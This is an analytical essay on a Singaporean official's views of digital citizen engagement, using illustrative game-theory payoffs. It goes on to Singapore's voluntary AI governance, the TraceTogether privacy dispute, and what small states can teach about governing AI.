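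| | Citizens willing | Citizens unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Government willing** | Real deliberation, in which both sides learn. Technology can share information, translate speech, summarise large numbers of views and help mediate. | Staged town halls with set questions. Technology can offer cheap, light ways to take part at first, such as prototypes and simulations. |
| **Government unwilling** | Grassroots movements without official backing. Technology can show officials successful examples and let them try deliberation through role play. | Little or nothing happens. Technology can help scattered enthusiasts find one another. |

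The grid helps officials avoid treating every failed consultation as a problem of technique. A better video platform won't fix a meeting if the ministry has already decided the outcome. Maniam similarly warns that digital tools could make unwilling groups even less willing, for example because they fear for their privacy, and that an online meeting does little to change who holds power.

But willingness is more closely tied to structure than he suggests. The politician who was "once bitten" became unwilling because a process had let expectations get out of control, and clear limits at the start might have kept him willing. Citizens also differ in how willing they are. Those who take part in a consultation are usually the keen ones, so a ministry can end up talking with willing citizens while most of the affected public is absent.

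Some of his examples also fit their categories badly. To illustrate how technology could win over reluctant officials, he cites an experiment in southern Chile in which people in six cities played policy advisers and had to agree on measures against air pollution. The experiment was about how residents saw the problem, not whether role play would change a sceptical official's mind.

### Why both sides may hold back

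Maniam uses game theory to explain why engagement might be rare. He argues that if neither side knows the other's motives, the payoffs may make it always rational for each to assume the other is unwilling to engage, so both hold back. This would be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

He gives no numbers, so the ones here are purely illustrative. The government's payoff comes first in each cell.

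| | Citizens engage | Citizens hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Government engages** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Government holds back** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side gets 2 if it holds back, whatever the other does. If it engages, it gets 3 if the other also engages and 0 if it doesn't. If it thinks the other will engage with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from engaging, which is greater than 2 only when *p* is above 2/3, so it should engage only then. A ministry that puts the chance at one half expects 1.5 from engaging and sensibly holds back, even though both sides would be better off if both engaged.

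In this game, however, mutual engagement is also an equilibrium, since a side that left would see its payoff fall from 3 to 2. The bad outcome arises when the sides doubt each other's engagement, and credible information can prevent it. Reducing the loss from engaging alone can also help. If a small online pilot raises the payoff from engaging alone from 0 to 1, the expected payoff from engaging becomes 1 + 2*p*, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This is probably the best argument for Maniam's suggestion that governments use technology to start small.

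Now suppose that each side does best by holding back while the other makes an effort. The government could get credit for a consultation that citizens take seriously and then ignore it, and citizens could give up none of their time and still benefit from a government that listens. If this outcome is worth 4 instead of 2 to the side that holds back, holding back is better whatever the other side does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side makes an effort, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side also holds back. Reassurance then doesn't help, because a ministry that is certain citizens will engage still has reason to exploit them.

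Maniam's remedies of repeated dealings and firm commitments suit this harsher game. If each side engages until the other cheats, and then never again, cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while honest engagement earns 3 every round. If *d* is the probability of another round, honest engagement earns at least as much as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* being at least 1/2. For a minister who expects to lose the next election, *d* may be lower than that.

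Commitment works differently, by making it harder to back out. Maniam mentions participatory budgeting in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, which allocated money for public welfare works only after citizens' delegates had made recommendations and the council had approved them. Another government could promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date. This commitment is weaker, but officials who have had a bad experience might accept it because it would require them to reply, not to agree.

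The essay doesn't distinguish between these two games, but a government should find out whether citizens doubt its intentions or have good reason to expect it to ignore them. The relationship-building Maniam recommends may be enough in the first case but could make citizens easier to exploit in the second.

### The German town halls and AI mediators

Maniam cites a German field experiment as showing how technology can help with unwilling citizens. During the pandemic, Wuttke and Foos invited people through Facebook to 16 town halls on Zoom with members of state and federal parliaments. Each politician hosted two and, in one chosen at random, practised "democratic persuasion", which meant making the case for democracy, discussing its trade-offs and responding to people's doubts.

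The experiment therefore randomised the persuasion. All the meetings were on Zoom, so comparing them can show whether the politicians' arguments made a difference, but not whether the technology did. Testing Maniam's claim would require assigning some people to an online meeting and others to a meeting in a hall, then seeing who came and whether they came back. The town halls do support the more limited point that politicians can hold such meetings online.

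Better evidence supports AI mediators, which Maniam recommends for willing participants who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to read a group's written opinions and draft a statement its members could share. The members criticised the draft and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

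This is good evidence that AI can help willing people find words they agree on, but much weaker evidence about the other three boxes in Maniam's grid, since the participants had already agreed to take part and no ministry had to act on the result. Agreement also isn't always the right goal. If a town is arguing about where to put a waste plant, the families who will live beside it may need the final report to record their objection, and a statement that everyone can accept might soften that objection.

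When a ministry uses AI to summarise thousands of consultation responses, another use Maniam suggests, the summary determines which views the decision-maker sees, as with the minister's two-page brief. A point that only 40 of 10,000 respondents raise could be trivial, or it could be that wheelchair users can't get through the new station. The ministry could publish the responses alongside the summary, have staff read a random sample, and ask groups with unusual needs whether the summary reflects what they wrote.

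Maniam also thinks citizens should help decide how governments use AI. In his Canadian talk, he said he had helped examine the national AI strategies of 20 leading digital governments, and that all of them made good use of six kinds of infrastructure. Five cover hardware, law, skills, a culture of experimentation, and preparation for the future. The sixth, civic infrastructure, brings citizens into the conversation about AI. Since he looked only at leading governments, he can't tell whether weaker ones lack these things or have them and still do badly.

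He suggested that a government can build people's capacity to take part in public life by convening a citizen jury, a small panel that hears evidence and makes recommendations. But it should stop organising such discussions when it begins to crowd out what community groups would do themselves. An AI system that can summarise every view and draft every compromise makes it easier for the state to go too far, because officials could come to feel that they have heard from the public without meeting anyone.

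## What Singapore and other small states can show about governing AI

As Deputy Secretary at Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, Maniam oversaw work on the digital economy, digital literacy and inclusion, and digital diplomacy, according to his University of Oxford profile. He also coordinated the country's global branding across ministries. In 2021 he told the Public Service Division that his team's top priority was "maximising the dividend and minimising the divide" as people adopted technology. The team also worked on data use agreements and digital chapters for free trade agreements. He said the ministry was thinking about how digitalisation could be part of foreign policy.

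Diplomacy matters here because Singapore is a small state, and countries with small populations usually have limited power to set international rules alone.

### Singapore's AI measures

The Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital sector, launched it in 2019, before Maniam joined the ministry. IMDA issued a second edition in January 2020. Firms using the framework decide how closely people should be involved in an AI decision based on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. For example, a shop can let software recommend shoes unsupervised, but a bank may want an employee to approve each loan refusal.

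In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit for checking AI systems against 11 principles. Its software tests for three of them, fairness, explainability and robustness, as Harjani (2025) explains in *Where Is Singapore’s AI Regulation Headed?*. For the other eight, including transparency and safety, a firm needs other evidence, such as records of how it built and supervises the system.

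Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand in June 2020. Much of it covers practical matters such as electronic invoices and data flows. On AI, the three governments agreed to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use, and to consider principles such as transparency and fairness, which they could do without passing any rules.

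Maniam's responsibilities included digital trade agreements, but nothing in his profiles or interviews shows that he negotiated this one or wrote the framework or AI Verify.

Singapore still governs AI mainly through existing laws and voluntary guidance. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) found no general AI law and no sign of one coming soon, though laws on personal data, road traffic and health products already covered some uses of AI. In January 2026 IMDA published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. In July IMDA published guidelines to help consumers use AI chatbots, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026).

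### The doctorate and the New Zealand comparison

Maniam has said little in public about small states and AI together. He came closest in his doctorate, where he studied what competencies governments need to digitise well, as he explained in the Civil Service College's *Data x Policy x Outcomes*. He compared how tax and social policy agencies went digital in Estonia, New Zealand and Singapore, according to a profile by Para Limes, an organisation whose governing board he sits on. Studying two kinds of agency in each country makes it easier to tell whether a pattern is national or specific to one agency's work.

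His main finding, that projects go better when the officials who deal with vendors understand the technology, applies to large states as well as small ones. He was still a Deputy Secretary while he worked on the thesis, as the Public Service Division's *Every Individual Who Works in Government is a Whole Person* (2021) shows. The job probably helped him understand how digital projects work, but it meant one of his three cases was his own employer.

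Maniam warns against copying Singapore, Estonia or New Zealand. He told the Civil Service College that ideas should first be shown to work in many settings.

In 2026 New Zealand's government announced plans to cut some 8,700 public service jobs, merge departments and adopt AI rapidly. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon named Singapore as a country that had applied AI better in government, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs*. That year Maniam gave an interview for an article about whether New Zealand could become the "Singapore of the South Pacific" and how the job cuts related to that idea. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, he spoke about Singapore's economic success.

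In *The push for a smaller public service*, Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026) considered it far from certain that fewer jobs and more AI would give taxpayers better value. Maniam's research suggests that if New Zealand cuts the officials who understand its systems before the AI works, it will have fewer people who can supervise the vendors. The country has already had one costly lesson with its school payroll system.

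The economies differ too. Easton's *New Zealand: A Small Economy in a Wide World* (2024) points out that Singapore sits in the middle of a large population, while New Zealand is remote and relies heavily on farming and other primary industries for its foreign earnings. Copying Singapore's civil service would not reduce New Zealand's distance from its customers.

### Can small states adopt AI faster?

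A small government has fewer offices to coordinate, so in principle it can introduce a new tool quickly. Singapore and Estonia are the obvious examples. The International Monetary Fund ranked Singapore first in the world for AI preparedness, as Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde note, but a country can be prepared for AI without using it widely. They also cite a 2023 survey in which over 67% of Singaporeans had used generative AI, though it had only 210 respondents.

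Estonia trains 10% of its public employees each year and wants its whole public sector to use AI by 2030, according to IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). At that rate, training everyone would take ten years, even if nobody left or needed retraining.

Small size also has disadvantages. Maniam estimates that checking a vendor's work takes up to ten specialists. Ten people are 0.5% of a government with 2,000 officials but 0.005% of one with 200,000, and the software may be equally hard to check in both. Officials from small states told IMDA that they lacked money, data and expertise, and that their home markets were too small for economies of scale. A Libyan official described a noticeable gap in AI progress among small countries. Wealth and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it decides, probably explain Singapore's speed better than its small population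 does.

Governments do not always aim to adopt AI as fast as possible. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country would adopt AI at a pace that let the benefits spread widely, according to Devaraj (2026) in *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*.

### Testing rules on a small scale

Other governments could learn from a small state that tries a rule first. Miro Plueckebaum, who founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub, argued in The Business Times in September 2026 that Singapore's institutions suit it to be a testbed as well as a convenor. Singapore has already started one such project, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which launched in February 2025 and aims to establish good practice in testing generative AI applications.

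The effect of voluntary rules is hard to measure because firms choose whether to follow them. Suppose 100 firms use AI to screen job applicants, and 20 of them volunteer for testing. A year later, 2 of the 20 volunteers have faced a justified complaint (10%), compared with 24 of the other 80 firms (30%). The volunteers' rate is two-thirds lower, but testing may not be the reason, because they might already have been the most careful firms and had the same 10% without it. IMDA could find out whether testing reduces complaints by offering it to a random half of the firms that applied, then comparing complaint rates in the two halves.

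The results of even a well-run trial may not apply in a larger country. A developer that dislikes a costly rule can leave a market of six million people far more easily than it can leave the European Union, so a strict rule might fail in Singapore and work in Europe. Small trials are probably most useful for technical questions, such as whether a fairness test gives the same result twice, because the answers depend least on market size.

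### Bringing other countries together

Singapore's strongest claim to offer lessons on governing AI is its work bringing small states together. In 1992 it helped set up the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that now has 108 members. In October 2022, while Maniam was at the ministry, the forum gained a digital branch. Its members wanted a collection of good practice on AI, so Singapore asked them about their difficulties and compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda. IMDA published it in September 2024, more than a year after Maniam left the ministry.

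The playbook covers skills and infrastructure, AI development and use, trust, and international partnerships, with examples from member countries. IMDA calls it a "seed" for discussion and plans to update it. IMDA thanks 24 countries, including Switzerland and Timor-Leste, for feedback and contributions. This is a respectable response, though most of the forum's members are not on the list.

Singapore also teaches other governments directly. From 2027 to 2029, it will train Pacific island officials in subjects including governance and AI, according to Wong Pei Ting's *Singapore renews training programmes for Pacific island officials* (2026).

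All this is good evidence that small states can help one another learn, but weaker evidence that they can change what large states do, which is also an aim of the playbook's call to amplify their "collective voice". The digital agreement with Chile and New Zealand is stronger evidence of such influence. Three small countries wrote it, and much larger ones wanted to join. South Korea, with some 50 million people, did so in 2024, and China has applied. However, the soft wording on AI made that part easy to accept.

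### What other countries cannot easily copy

Singapore's voluntary approach depends on the government's ability to impose tougher rules quickly. One party has dominated the country's politics for decades, and Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde stress that the state can legislate faster and with less opposition than many others. A firm in Singapore therefore has a reason to follow guidance that it could legally ignore. If a government with a divided parliament copied the guidance, firms might reasonably conclude that they could ignore it without consequences.

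Dependence on foreign technology is a problem for nearly every small state. Researchers and other experts interviewed for *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (Verstappen, 2025) complained of too little computing power and too few large datasets. Singapore has little room for data centres, its climate makes them expensive to cool, and its universities struggle to match the salaries at large technology firms.

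Wu (2025) argues in *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* that a small state can protect itself by becoming indispensable. Singapore hosts both American and Chinese technology firms, more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables, so a large power that cut it off would also hurt its own companies. That gives Singapore some bargaining power, but its data centres still need imported chips, and a foreign developer can still withdraw a model. Wu quotes a regional AI developer who asked what would happen if Western powers decided "to turn their models off". Singapore has put over S$1 billion into building its own capacity, which may give it more time but won't make it self-sufficient.

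Studying only leading countries is a problem here too. If 40 small states set up digital academies and 8 of them become leaders, researchers who study only those 8 will find an academy in every one and miss the 32 that had academies but did not become leaders. The Forum of Small States would be a good place to look for such countries, since its members include Lesotho and Suriname as well as Estonia.

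### The TraceTogether dispute

TraceTogether, launched in March 2020, was a contact-tracing app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Ministers assured the public that the data was for contact tracing. In January 2021, the government acknowledged that police could also obtain it for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. *Singapore: The Improbable Nation*, an online history, calls the result the most serious crisis of public trust in the country's digital governance. In February 2021, Parliament passed a law restricting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

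GovTech, the government's technology agency, developed the app with the Ministry of Health. The Smart Nation office in the Prime Minister's Office, not Maniam's ministry, was responsible for the programme.

The dispute complicates the case for learning from Singapore. The government corrected the law within weeks, which many countries could not have done. But it had to do so because ministers had made a promise without considering the broad powers the police already had. Those powers meant the promise could fail without any official breaking the law. The correction came too late to inform the decisions of people who had joined the programme because of that promise.

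A government that launches an AI health adviser could face the same problem, because people might tell the adviser things they would never tell the police. Before launch, officials should list every law that would let another agency demand the conversations, and Parliament should limit those powers where necessary, because a privacy notice alone can't limit them.

### International bodies and advanced AI

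Maniam co-chaired the World Economic Forum's council on the future of technology policy from January 2022 to December 2024, and was also a serving official for the first year and a half. He chairs the South African government's international advisory group on digital transformation and has advised the British government on its central digital organisation, according to Para Limes. He is also Senior Fellow for Advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, where he advises on how governments can adopt, regulate and oversee emerging technologies.

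Maniam belongs to the OECD's expert group on AI futures, whose work the OECD drew on for a 2024 report. The report listed ten priority risks, including developers racing one another at the expense of safety, and harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI with human values. These are collective conclusions, so they don't show how Maniam himself would rank the risks.

Maniam has said little under his own name about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Even the two bad futures in his Canadian talk were about AI's effect on existing arrangements. In February 2026 he launched a four-part documentary on how emerging technologies are changing power, society and public policy, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

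Harjani observed in 2025 that Singapore's government had also avoided the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and preferred to deal with problems it could address at the time. A government that followed Maniam's own advice to imagine the best and plan for the worst would instead write at least one scenario in which such systems arrive, and work out what a country that doesn't build them could still do.
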